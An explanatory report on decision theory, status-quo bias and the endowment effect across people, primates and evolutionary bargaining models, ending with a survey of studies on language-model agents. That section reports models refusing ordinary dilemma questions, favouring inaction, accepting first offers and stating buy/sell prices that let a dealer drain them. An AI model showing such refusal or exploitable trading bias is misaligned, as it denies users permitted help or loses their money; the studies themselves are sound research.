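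Elga considers several rules that would save the $5 and objects to all of them:

- The agent could bet as if the chance of rain were 45%, the midpoint of its range. It would then take both bets, but it would also have to value a $100 rain ticket at exactly $45. The range was supposed to avoid that kind of precision.
- Declining the dry bet could narrow the agent's range to 60–80%, which would make the rain bet attractive. But then the agent changes its opinion without any new evidence. By the same logic, putting on a rain poncho should make someone more confident of rain.
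- The agent could plan to take the rain bet if it declines the dry one, or refuse to complete a bad series of choices. But the rain bet has the same consequences for someone who never had the chance to take the dry bet, and that person may decline it. Since the agent cares only about money, Elga sees no reason to treat the two cases differently.

The objection to planning assumes separability. Resolute agents and agents that follow Thornley's rule don't satisfy separability, so the objection gives them no reason to give up their range.

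### Getting the $5 through foresight

Another reply, which doesn't require the agent to honor a plan, uses a rule called maximin. The agent works out each option's expected value under every estimate in its range and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (Mahtani 2016) explains how this works when the agent looks ahead. If it has accepted the dry bet, adding the rain bet guarantees $5, while stopping there has an expected value as low as −$5, so it would add the rain bet. If it has declined the dry bet, the rain bet has an expected value as low as −$7.50, so it would decline that too. At the start, it is therefore choosing between a sure $5 and nothing, so it takes both bets.

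Chandler proves that a maximin agent never declines both bets, whatever its range. He assumes that the agent remembers its first choice and expects to stay rational and keep its opinions. If the agent's lowest estimate of the chance of rain is above 40%, it would take the rain bet after declining the dry one. If the lowest estimate is 40% or less, declining the dry bet is worth at most $0 in the worst case and accepting it is worth at least $5, so the agent accepts the dry bet.

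Elga originally listed a version of maximin among the rules that allow an agent to decline both bets, but withdrew this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012). A maximin agent does collect the $5 here, but Elga noted that in other cases it will sometimes pay to avoid receiving relevant information.

Foresight helps less under looser rules, such as one that lets the agent choose any option that is best under at least one of its estimates. Once it has the dry bet, it may stop there, which is best if the chance of rain is 10%, or add the rain bet, which is best if the chance is 80%. It can't predict which it will do, so it can't count on the $5, and Chandler shows that it may decline both bets. Mahtani argues that any agent with a range of estimates will bet in an unstable and unpredictable way. This would also undermine the defense of maximin, which relies on the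 agent predicting its own later choice. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) defend ranges and argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong.

Even an agent with inertia can gain the $5 if it treats its plan as the status quo, as Bewley suggests, because under every estimate taking both bets beats a plan to do nothing. Inertia costs the agent the $5 only when the agent applies it to one offer at a time.

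| Rule | Offers of B and then A+ | Two bets |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every trade | Ends with A | Declines both |
| Keep the current holding, one offer at a time | Ends with A | Declines both |
| Toss a coin over unranked offers | May end with A | May decline both |
| Look ahead and choose by the worst case | Gets A+ | Takes both |
| Compare whole series of choices | Never ends with A | Never declines both |

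### How often people stay put

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, measured how much people favor an option just because it is the current one. They gave 486 students, mostly in business schools, a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one question, some students had inherited money and had to choose an investment. Others had inherited a portfolio already invested mainly in one of the options, and the question said that switching would cost almost nothing. The table gives the percentage who chose each investment when there were four to choose from:

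| Investment | Already held it | Held only cash | Held something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk shares | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk shares | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

Some of these groups had fewer than 20 people, so the individual figures are rough. Across all the questions, this formula fitted the answers well:

Share choosing an option when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × share choosing it when nothing is

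If half of the students would otherwise choose an option, about 59% choose it when it is the status quo. One way to read the formula is that 17% of people keep whatever they have, and the other 83% choose as if they had nothing yet. This reading illustrates the size of the effect, but the data don't show that the two groups exist.

Students also stuck with their own earlier choices. In a question about an airline, they leased planes for one year and then for the next, with no charge for changing the fleet. When the forecast for the first year was bad, 57% chose a small fleet, but only 43% did when a bad forecast came after a good year. Each group had only about 25 students, so this is weak evidence by itself.

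The students weren't paid, and nothing depended on their answers. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected the bias to be stronger in real life, where people also have habits, reputations and past efforts to defend. They also found it in two sets of real decisions, by comparing new employees with people who had already chosen. Harvard staff tended to stay in their first health plan, and college teachers rarely changed how they split their pension savings, though changing was easy.

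Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with 311 Americans and then another 316, after publishing their plans. They found the bias in questions about a safety budget, investments and college jobs, but little sign of it in a question about the color of a new car. They suggest that people may have imagined costs that weren't in the questions, such as moving house for a new job, whereas changing the color of a car on order costs nothing and brings no surprises. If so, some of what looks like bias is a sensible allowance for costs, and the true loss is smaller than it appears.

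In *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, Pilli and Nallur (2025) used a chatbot to ask 756 people the other three questions. After a simple warm-up task, the results matched the earlier ones on two of the three.

### What staying put costs

These percentages show how often people keep what they have, but not how much they lose by it. Someone who keeps the slightly worse of two similar investments loses very little. Another question from Samuelson and Zeckhauser comes closer to measuring the loss in money. They asked 58 students how much extra rent a firm should pay to move from an old office to a better-located new one, and asked 75 others how large a rent cut it should demand to move the other way. In both cases, the new landlord would cover the moving costs.

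The students would pay 10.1% of the new building's rent to move in but wanted 22.4% of it to move out. If the new building's advantage is worth the average of the two, 16.25%, they acted as if moving carried an extra cost equal to 38% of that advantage.

This is like a trading margin. Suppose a new office is worth an extra $10,000 a year to a firm, and the firm moves only if it would gain more than $3,800 after paying the extra rent. It agrees to pay $6,000 more but refuses to pay $7,000 more, so it misses a gain of $3,000. If the extra rent is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $10,000, the firm refuses 38% of the moves that would benefit it. Those moves have the smallest gains, so together they account for only 0.38², or about a seventh, of the total gain. An agent whose margin equals its largest error can do worse than this firm, because it may refuse true gains of up to twice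 the margin.

In a 1990 study, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave mugs to half of a class of 44 students and let the class trade them for money. Since chance decided who got a mug, about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. In four rounds of trading, only 4, 1, 2 and 2 did. Owners typically asked about twice as much as the other students would pay. The same students had traded tokens with fixed cash values almost exactly as predicted, so the market itself didn't prevent the mug trades.

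The missing trades may not have been missed gains. If owning a mug made students like it more, those who kept theirs lost nothing, judged by their new preferences. In 2005, Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler challenged the experiment because they suspected that people misunderstood the pricing task. When they gave subjects training, paid practice and anonymity, owners no longer asked more for a mug than other people would pay.

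In 2003, John List published an experiment that didn't involve prices. At a sports-card show, he gave people one of two collectibles at random and offered to swap it for the other. About half should have wanted to swap. Around 45% of dealers did, but only 23% of ordinary collectors. Among the collectors, nearly half of the frequent traders swapped, compared with about 7% of the others. Trading experience may reduce the reluctance to swap, though people who don't mind swapping may also trade more often.

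Losses are easier to measure in health insurance because the plans differ mostly in their financial terms. Benjamin Handel studied a large American firm that made its employees choose a new plan one year, then let their choices carry over as prices changed. For some employees, one plan became worse than another no matter how much care they needed, yet most of those already in it stayed. In his 2013 paper, Handel estimated that the average employee acted as if switching cost about $2,000. He also found that helping employees switch to better plans could lower welfare overall, because healthy and sick employees would sort themselves into different plans and drive up the price of the more generous one.

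### When refusing is cheap

Whether a defense is worth its cost depends on the offers an agent receives. Suppose three agents each get 100 offers. Each good offer is worth $10 on average, and each hostile one costs the agent $20. The first agent refuses everything. The second can't tell good offers from bad and accepts everything. The third has a margin large enough to stop every hostile offer, but it loses a seventh of the value of the good ones, like the firm in the office example.

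| Good offers | Hostile offers | Refuse all | Accept all | Use a margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | $0 | $850 | $814 |
| 50 | 50 | $0 | −$500 | $429 |
| 10 | 90 | $0 | −$1,700 | $86 |

More generally, let p be the share of good offers, G the average gain from one, L the loss from a hostile one, and s the share of the gains that the margin misses. The margin is better than accepting everything when:

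(1 − p) × L > s × p × G

With the numbers above, this holds when there are fewer than 14 good offers for every hostile one. Refusing everything beats accepting everything when fewer than two-thirds of the offers are good, but it never beats the margin in this table.

That changes if examining an offer costs something. At $1 per offer, the agent with the margin would spend $100 in the most hostile market to gain $86, so it would do better not to look. Someone who hangs up on every stranger trying to sell her something is in the same position, because good offers are rare among those calls and each offer takes time to check.

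An employee who can change her health plan once a year is in the opposite position. Her employer has already screened the plans, so a hostile offer is unlikely. An hour of comparing them could save her hundreds of dollars, and if she doesn't look, she may miss the same saving again the next year.

The share of hostile offers may also depend on the agent's rule for accepting trades. An agent that accepts everything will attract exploiters once they hear about it, so even if 95 of its last 100 offers were good, it can't assume the same of the next 100. An agent with a reliable margin gives exploiters no reason to come. But if that agent becomes known for refusing nearly everything, people with good offers may stop coming too.

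## Why might evolution or bargaining favor overvaluing what one owns?

Reluctance to trade can also get an agent a better price, because someone who really wants what it has may offer more. Some economists think this explains the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more to sell something than they would pay to buy it. If people who overvalue their possessions get better terms when they trade, they will prosper, and the trait will spread through inheritance or imitation.

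### Better terms for a reluctant owner

Huck, Kirchsteiger and Oechssler (2003), in *Learning to Like What You Have*, describe a world of barter. Some people own one unit of a good, say fish, and others own one unit of another, say grain. They meet in random pairs, trade part of what they have, and eat the result. Their fitness, F, depends only on what they eat, and a mixed diet is best. But a fish owner bargains as if her payoff were:

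U = F(fish, grain) + e × fish

Here e is the strength of her endowment effect. A grain owner has the same formula with grain in the last term. If e is positive, the fish owner actually likes her fish more than its value to her health would justify, so she isn't bluffing.

The two agree on the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of their gains over having no deal. A higher e makes having no deal less bad for the fish owner, so her partner must give her better terms. It also leaves her eating more fish, relative to grain, than is best for her. Huck and colleagues prove that when e is zero or negative, a small increase always means she gains more fitness from better terms than she loses from a worse diet.

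Suppose fitness is the square root of the fish someone eats plus the square root of the grain. The table shows what happens when each person's e is either 0 or 0.2:

| Her e | His e | Fish she gives up | Grain he gives up | Her fitness | His fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 40% | 47% | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 47% | 40% | 1.36 | 1.46 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 37% | 37% | 1.40 | 1.40 |

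She does better with an e of 0.2 whichever partner she meets. But when both have it, they trade less and are both slightly worse off than if neither had it.

A population is stable only if no rare newcomer with a different e does better than its members. A population without the endowment effect is unstable, because a newcomer with a small positive e gets better terms from everyone. Huck and colleagues show that this holds for any process in which fitter types grow faster, including imitation of people who do well. People with a negative e die out, and some people with a positive e always remain. The proof doesn't establish that the population settles on a single value.

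The argument works only if the partner can tell, at least roughly, how attached she is. If he can't, he has no reason to offer her more, and her attachment only makes her turn down good deals. Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, finds the same problem in the ultimatum game, where one person proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. In this game, people committed to rejecting low offers die out unless the proposer can observe their commitment.

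People's attachment to what they own is sincere, so they can't switch it off when it doesn't help them. Huck and colleagues say this is why owners still ask high prices in experimental markets where nobody can haggle.

### The deals that toughness loses

The fish and grain owners always reach an agreement. *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, by Aviad Heifetz and Ella Segev, is about bargaining that can fail. *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences* (Heifetz, Segev and Talley, 2004) has an example, which is easier to follow in dollars.

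A seller and a buyer each privately know what an item is worth to them, and each value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Each names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. The seller asks for more than her value and the buyer offers less than his, so they trade only when the item is worth at least $25 more to him than to her.

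Now suppose that while they bargain, the seller feels the item is worth ε more to her than it is, and the buyer feels it is worth τ less to him. Each knows how large the other's bias is. Counting $100 as 1, the seller's true average profit per meeting is:

U(1 − ε − τ)³ + P(1 − ε − τ)²ε

Here U is her average profit per meeting when neither trader is biased, and P is the chance that they trade. The first term is the profit she perceives. The second is the extra ε she makes on each sale without noticing, because the item was worth less to her than she felt it was. The buyer's formula is the same, with his own U and with τ in place of the last ε.

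If neither side starts with a bias, a small increase in ε gains the seller P and costs her 3U per unit of bias. A small bias therefore benefits her if U/P, her average profit on a completed sale, is less than 1/3, or about $33. In this example it is $25. Heifetz and Segev show that when this condition holds for both sides, the biases settle at a level where neither side would do better with more or less, which here is $10 each.

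| Who has a $10 bias | Chance of trade | Seller's profit per meeting | Buyer's profit per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28% | $7.03 | $7.03 |
| Only the seller | 23% | $7.40 | $5.13 |
| Both | 18% | $5.40 | $5.40 |

A seller whose bias makes her a tough bargainer gains 37 cents per meeting if the buyer is unbiased. When both are biased, they lose more than a third of their trades, and each earns 23% less than if neither were biased. Neither can do better by dropping the bias alone, since a seller who did so while facing a biased buyer would earn only $5.13.

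Heifetz and colleagues also find that paying people to reach agreement makes them tougher, because they have more to bargain over. A subsidy large enough to maximize their true gains would raise each bias from $10 to about $17.

### Respect for possession

Toughness can also cause fights. In *The evolution of private property*, Gintis (2007) explains the endowment effect as respect for property where no court enforces it. His model is loosely based on a game from biology in which two animals compete for the same thing.

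Suppose an animal gains 4 points by getting a patch of sunlight and loses 10 by being beaten in a fight. A hawk always fights. A dove gives way to any animal that fights, and when two doves meet, each has an even chance of getting the patch. A third type, called bourgeois, fights if it was there first and gives way if it wasn't.

In a population of bourgeois animals, each is the owner in half of its contests and the intruder in the other half. They never fight each other, and each averages 2. A hawk in this population gets the patch unopposed half the time and has to fight the other half. A fight is worth (4 − 10)/2 = −3 on average, so the hawk averages 0.5. A dove averages 1. Neither hawks nor doves can invade, and this holds whenever the harm from losing a fight exceeds the value of the patch.

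A bourgeois animal will risk injury for a patch it holds but not for the same patch when another animal holds it, as if owning the patch made it more valuable. Gintis gives the example of the speckled wood butterfly, which Davies studied near Oxford. The males mate more successfully in shafts of sunlight, and only about 60% of them hold one at any time. Owners still keep their territories when intruders arrive, though this could partly be because better fighters get the territories in the first place.

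This rule better explains why an owner resists a thief than why she refuses a buyer. If she values the patch at 3 and the intruder values it at 5, both gain if she sells it for 4. *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games* shows that owners who will sell at such prices do better than those who only defend what they have, so refusing a good price needs another explanation.

### When the offer is bad news

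An owner may have such a reason if the other person knows more than she does. Suppose a candidate has a post worth $40,000 to her. Another post is worth $50,000 if its funding is secure and $20,000 if it isn't, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that it isn't. The second post is worth $44,000 on average, so she would pick it from a list of the two.

But the dean knows about the funding, and he offers her a swap. She thinks he would certainly do this if the funding were insecure, but only one time in ten if it were secure. The chance that it is insecure, given his offer, is:

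0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 71%

The second post is now worth only about $28,600 to her, so she should keep her own. Refusing the swap maximizes her expected utility under one fixed utility function, though someone who had seen her pick the second post from the list might accuse her of status-quo bias. She should have accepted the same offer if a lottery had produced it.

Frenkel, Heller and Teper (2017), in *The Endowment Effect as Blessing*, model the same problem in barter. Each trader knows the quality of her own good but not her partner's, and every good is worth more to the partner than to its owner by a factor both know. Suppose goods are worth between $20 and $100 to their owners, with all values equally likely, and the factor is 1.5. The average good is then worth $60 to its owner and $90 to her partner.

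However, owners keep their best goods. If everyone allows for this, they trade only goods worth up to $60. The goods on offer are then worth an average of $40 to their owners and $60 to whoever receives them, so someone with a good worth $80 should refuse to trade, even though the average good in the population would be worth $90 to her. If the factor were 1, so that nobody gained from trading, only the owners of $20 goods would be willing to trade.

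Many people don't make this allowance, a mistake known as the winner's curse. A trader who makes no allowance at all expects to receive $90, so she gives up goods worth up to $90. If everyone else reasons correctly, she gets only $60 on average in return.

An endowment effect can cancel this mistake. If a $60 good feels to her like a $90 one, she will again trade only goods worth up to $60. For this to work whatever the factor is, she must overvalue poor goods by a larger proportion and the best goods not at all. She then trades exactly as a perfect reasoner would, and her partners don't need to know about either bias.

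Frenkel and colleagues accept that both biases cause losses elsewhere, for example in trades where everyone can see the quality of the goods, so someone with neither bias does slightly better overall. But unbiased newcomers may take a long time to replace a biased population if children can inherit each trait from a different parent, because many of the newcomers' children will have only one of the two biases and will trade badly. The biases can still shrink together in small steps until the population loses them, but this happens very slowly if barter matters much more than everything else.

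### Apes, monkeys and hunter-gatherers

If the endowment effect is an old inherited trait, other primates might have it too. Vanderbilt University (2012) describes research by Owen Jones and Sarah Brosnan, who used evolutionary theory to predict when the effect would appear and found it in chimpanzees as well as people. But the evidence that Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, review is mixed:

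| Animals | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzees (2007) | An endowment effect for food, but the opposite for toys |
| Great apes (2011) | An effect for food, except in orangutans, and none for tools |
| Chimpanzees (2012) | An effect for tools they could use at once to get food, but not for tools with no immediate use |
| Capuchin monkeys (2006 and 2008) | Loss aversion and an endowment effect |

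This pattern fits an evolutionary explanation, because food and useful tools matter more to survival than toys. It also fits caution about letting go of food before getting something in return. The researchers had trained the animals to trade in a laboratory, so the experiments don't establish that wild animals behave this way.

Apicella and colleagues ran an experiment with the Hadza, hunter-gatherers who live around Lake Eyasi in northern Tanzania. Tourists often visit one area and buy bows and arrows, but they rarely reach camps elsewhere. The researchers gave each of 91 adults a packet of biscuits and offered to swap it for a different packet, then did the same with lighters. They assigned the items at random, so about half of the people should have wanted to swap.

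| | Isolated camps | Camps with many tourists |
|---|---|---|
| People | 45 | 46 |
| Offers accepted | 53% | 25% |
| 95% confidence interval | 43–64% | 16–34% |

People reluctant to trade could have moved to the tourist area, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Among people in the three tourist camps and the two isolated camps west of the lake, only 3.8% of social ties linked the two groups. Within each area, distance from the main village made no difference.

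If the isolated Hadza resemble early humans, early humans probably didn't have the endowment effect, which counts against the idea that evolution fixed it in everyone long ago. But this doesn't refute the bargaining models, because they concern barter between strangers, and the Hadza share most of their food and demand the surplus of anyone who has more than they need. Apicella and colleagues suggest that this way of life might suppress an inherited tendency. The effect could also spread by imitation where people start selling to outsiders, as the model of Huck and colleagues allows.

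The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the people near the tourists had encountered new goods and customs as well as markets. More market experience also doesn't always mean a stronger effect, as List found with card traders.

### Explanations that don't need evolution

*A Better Explanation Of The Endowment Effect* (Simmons, 2015) argues against the usual explanation, loss aversion. Weaver and Frederick proposed an alternative in 2012, that people want to avoid a bad deal compared with the usual price. Suppose a mug is worth $3 to someone and costs $6 in shops. She won't pay more than $3 for it, but if she owns it, she may ask for nearly $6 because selling for less would feel like being cheated.

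The isolated Hadza live largely without money, so they may have had no usual prices to compare with. Apicella and colleagues say their result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. It is less clear why wanting a fair price would stop the other Hadza from swapping one packet of biscuits for another.

Overvaluing what one owns may also come from the order in which people consider their reasons. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed in 2007 that owners think first of reasons to keep a thing, which makes reasons to part with it harder to bring to mind. If so, overvaluing possessions need not have helped our ancestors.

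The way an experiment is run can also make people reluctant to trade, as Plott and Zeiler argued about the mug experiments. Apicella and colleagues therefore used two procedures with the Hadza. Some people held their item before deciding whether to swap. Others saw both items on the ground while a coin toss decided which was theirs, and received one only after choosing. People in the tourist area were about 32 percentage points less likely to swap than those outside it under the first procedure and 21 points less likely under the second, so holding the item can't explain the whole difference.

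### Protection from what?

These models explain how an owner might get better terms, avoid fights, or escape trades with people who know more than she does, but none of them is about money pumps. Everyone in the bargaining models has complete and transitive preferences at the time of a trade, and nobody makes a series of offers designed to bring a trader back to where she started.

Caution about better-informed partners doesn't help against a money pump as decision theorists define it, because the agent knows every offer in advance. She learns nothing new about the contracts from the dean's wish to trade. In real life, the same caution might make her suspicious of him and save her money, but only as a side effect.

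An evolved attachment could also work as a trading margin for someone whose judgments are slightly incoherent. But its size would depend on bargaining rather than on her errors. The $10 bias in the example comes from the range of values and the rules for setting the price. If her judgments were off by an average of $15 per swap around some cycle, an exploiter could still take almost $5 per swap after she added $10 to the value of whatever she held.

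Arguing that the endowment effect evolved to prevent losses from money pumps would require evidence that our ancestors had cyclic preferences and met people who exploited those preferences. It would also require explaining why evolution added a reluctance to trade instead of removing the cycles.

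## Do language-model agents favor the status quo, defaults and what they hold?

A language model is a program that predicts text, and companies now use these models to build agents that can search, book and buy things for their users. The models learn from text written by people, who often favor what they already have. If the agents picked up people's reluctance to trade, it might protect them from exploiters, but it could also make their users miss good deals.

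Studies of this question often mix up imitation, advice and the model's own choices. In the example of the research post and the teaching post, a researcher could tell a model to answer as a candidate who holds the research post, or ask it to advise that candidate. She could also give the model itself something to hold and let it trade. A model might imitate status-quo bias perfectly, advise against it, and show none when it trades for itself. Only its own trades directly show whether it would keep its money, and researchers have studied those least.

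### What models copy from people

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B each question twice, once with a detail that tends to bias people and once without it. On questions about judgment, the detail shifted the models' answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. These questions cover sunk costs, neglect of base rates and the influence of irrelevant numbers as well as status-quo bias, so the averages don't show how much status-quo bias the models have. Shifts in opposite directions may also have canceled out. The averages don't compare the models with people.

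The same models strongly favored the option that came first. On opinion questions, they picked it 77–79% of the time, when chance would give about 37%. Prompts designed to reduce bias weakened this preference a lot but made the answers about judgment slightly worse.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, studied how a model might acquire an economic bias. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B about two imaginary currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one, and said that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then favored Tenits themselves, though less so when this cost them more. They favored Tenits even when people's choices showed no bias toward the currency, such as a preference for 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, which are worth less.

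In another experiment, the models read a summary of research on loss aversion and then decided whether to accept coin tosses, such as one to win $6 or lose $5. The summaries came from three reviews, which estimated that losses count 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07 times as much as gains. Yechiam and Tarabeih ran each model 100 times with each summary. The higher the estimate in the summary, the more loss-averse the models' choices were, even though the research described loss aversion as a bias.

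However, the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, so the models may just have been following it. Copying text from a prompt is also different from learning a bias during training.

### Imitating people who stay put

Two studies asked models to predict how particular people would choose. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had a chatbot ask 1,100 people three of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions, in neutral and status-quo versions. GPT-4 and GPT-5 models then received each person's demographic details and chat transcript and had to choose as that person would. The models' answers closely reproduced the human status-quo bias.

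The second study, *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), had 1,648 participants and added three questions about how wording affects choices. A demanding conversation beforehand strengthened some of the biases, and the models reproduced this effect too. The GPT-4 family matched people's behavior better than GPT-5 or the open models did.

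These results show that models contain a good deal of information about how people choose, but a model can imitate a person's status-quo bias without having that bias itself. The training data may also have included accounts of the original 1988 experiment or the 2021 replication. Such accounts are less likely to explain how the models reproduced the effect of a demanding conversation, since that was a new part of the design.

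### Advice to do nothing

Omission bias is people's tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, looked for it in models that gave advice and in models that imitated research participants. According to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, they compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and more strongly than people did.

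In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found the same bias. They also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could change the decision. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models showed both biases in more everyday dilemmas too, while people showed neither.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested newer models with 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, your car has badly injured a deer, and a friend could end its suffering. In the first version, he waits for your instruction, and the question is whether you will have him kill the deer. In the second, he is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop him. A model that cares only about the outcome should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. The table gives results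 for seven of the 13 models:

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 72% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22% | 2% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | Under 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

Omission bias isn't confined to the models of 2024, but it varies widely. Grok 4.3 leans slightly the other way, and Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly does. Lee and colleagues had no human sample for comparison, and they chose dilemmas on which ethical theories disagree, which raised the rates of inaction. The eight models in their main test chose inaction twice in 30% of these dilemmas, but in only 17% of a random sample from the full set.

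In this test, "no" always means doing nothing, so a model that tends to answer "no" gets the same score as one that favors inaction. GPT-4o, the exception in the study by Cheung and colleagues, also has the lowest rate here. We would expect this if much of the apparent omission bias in other models came from a habit of answering "no", but one model isn't enough evidence to establish it.

The models had to answer in one word. When Lee and colleagues let the eight main models reason step by step first, double inaction fell from 30% to 14%, but double action rose from 6% to 14%. Asking them to imagine the situation with the default reversed raised double inaction to 57%.

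### Agents that buy and sell

When agents shop, they seem to accept offers too quickly. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where agents received proposals from competing businesses, every model tested favored the first proposal. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time. The second and third proposals often won only 0–7% of the time. *PriceBench* (2026) reports that this made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality.

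A product's position on the page also affects whether agents choose it. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a benchmark in which shopping agents based on Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini chose products from the top half of the page 77% of the time.

In both results, the agents acted like a house hunter who takes the first acceptable house. This isn't status-quo bias, because the agents didn't own the first product or hold the first proposal as a default, and an agent attached to its current position would keep its money and wait.

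*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested more directly for an endowment effect by asking models for buying and selling prices for the same consumer goods. With neutral wording, all the models tested, including small Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 models, gave lower selling prices than buying prices, the reverse of the human pattern.

This reversed gap makes an agent easier to exploit than having no attachment at all would. If an agent would sell a mug for $4 and buy one for $6, a dealer can buy its mug for $4, sell it back for $6, and repeat this until the agent runs out of money. But the models only stated prices, so we don't know whether they would keep trading at those prices after losing money. We also don't know whether larger, more recent models have the same gap.

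A model can also favor its own earlier answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tended to keep its first answer when that answer was visible. The bias disappeared when the model was told that the same answer came from another model. This resembles an ownership effect, although an answer isn't a possession.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 for something similar in search tasks. Whether earlier work was the agent's own or someone else's had no clear effect in any model. In one comparison, though, an agent's rate of switching strategy was 63.5 percentage points lower after a record of dead-end searches than after a neutral record of about the same length. But many runs ended early, and agents that reached a search the researchers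 hadn't rigged usually did switch.

### Other reasons a model might seem to stay put

A model that keeps "Option A" may be choosing it only because of its label or because it comes first in a list. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between two identical investment portfolios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0 on an index where 1 would mean treating both labels alike. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgments, and concluded that earlier findings about those judgments don't hold up.

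Wording also affects prices. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred buying prices from models' choices and found that paraphrasing the questions produced a wide spread of prices. If a selling question and a buying question differ in more than who owns the mug, the gap between the prices may come from the other differences.

Safety training can also make a model look cautious. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) measured how much money models required to justify various inconveniences to a user. For a stimulus at half the user's pain tolerance, several models started accepting at €1–5 and GPT-4o at almost €150, while Mixtral refused at any price. Yet Mixtral tended to accept any sum, however small, for making the user wait another hour for a meal. Its refusal may reflect a rule against causing pain rather than a high price for it.

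How researchers count refusals affects how biased toward inaction a model appears. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, OpenAI's o1-mini declined to answer 33% of requests for advice about pushing a man off a bridge to save others, and said "no" to only 19%. Counting the refusals as "no" would make it look much more biased toward inaction. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, the researchers instead sent a follow-up prompt asking the model to choose, which could produce an answer it would not otherwise have given.

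The role assigned in the prompt can also hide or create a bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 for the endowment effect by asking it to take the perspective of a coin collector, so it tested how the model imitates a collector. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) tells its models that they are rational, profit-maximizing traders. If a model followed that instruction well, we would learn little from its choices about how it behaves without the instruction.

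### Randomizing what the agent holds

A cleaner test would copy John List's sports-card experiment, giving the agent one of two goods, A or B, at random and offering to swap it for the other. If the agent isn't attached to what it holds, it should be equally likely to end with A whichever good it started with. If it ends with A 70% of the time when it starts with A but 40% when it starts with B, the difference of 30 percentage points measures its attachment. Runs in which the agent starts with neither good and chooses one would show which it prefers.

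The researcher should also randomize the order of the goods, their labels, and whether "yes" means swapping or keeping. Suppose a model has no preference between two goods but answers "no" 80% of the time. If the question is "Do you want to swap?", it keeps its good in 80% of the runs and appears to favor what it holds. If the question is "Do you want to keep it?", it keeps its good in only 20%. With an equal mix of the two questions, it keeps its good in half the runs, as expected from a model with no preference.

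Invented goods would make it harder for the model to recall a famous experiment. The researcher should report refusals separately, and she needs to test many different pairs of goods, because running the same question 100 times measures how consistently a model answers it but gives little evidence of how the model would answer others.

She could then add money to the offered good until the agent swaps. The amount added would be the agent's trading margin in dollars. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) uses a similar method to find how large a price premium a marketing cue can offset for a shopping agent.

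### Would these tendencies protect an agent?

An agent that favors inaction lets events take their course even when it will lose what it holds, so it isn't necessarily following status quo maintenance. Such an agent keeps contract A if the dean offers to swap it for A−, but loses $20 if he announces that he will make the swap unless it objects. An exploiter who can set the default can therefore profit from the bias, as a company does when it renews a subscription at a higher price unless the customer cancels. An agent that tends to say "no" has a similar weakness, because the exploiter can choose a question to which "no" is the answer he wants.

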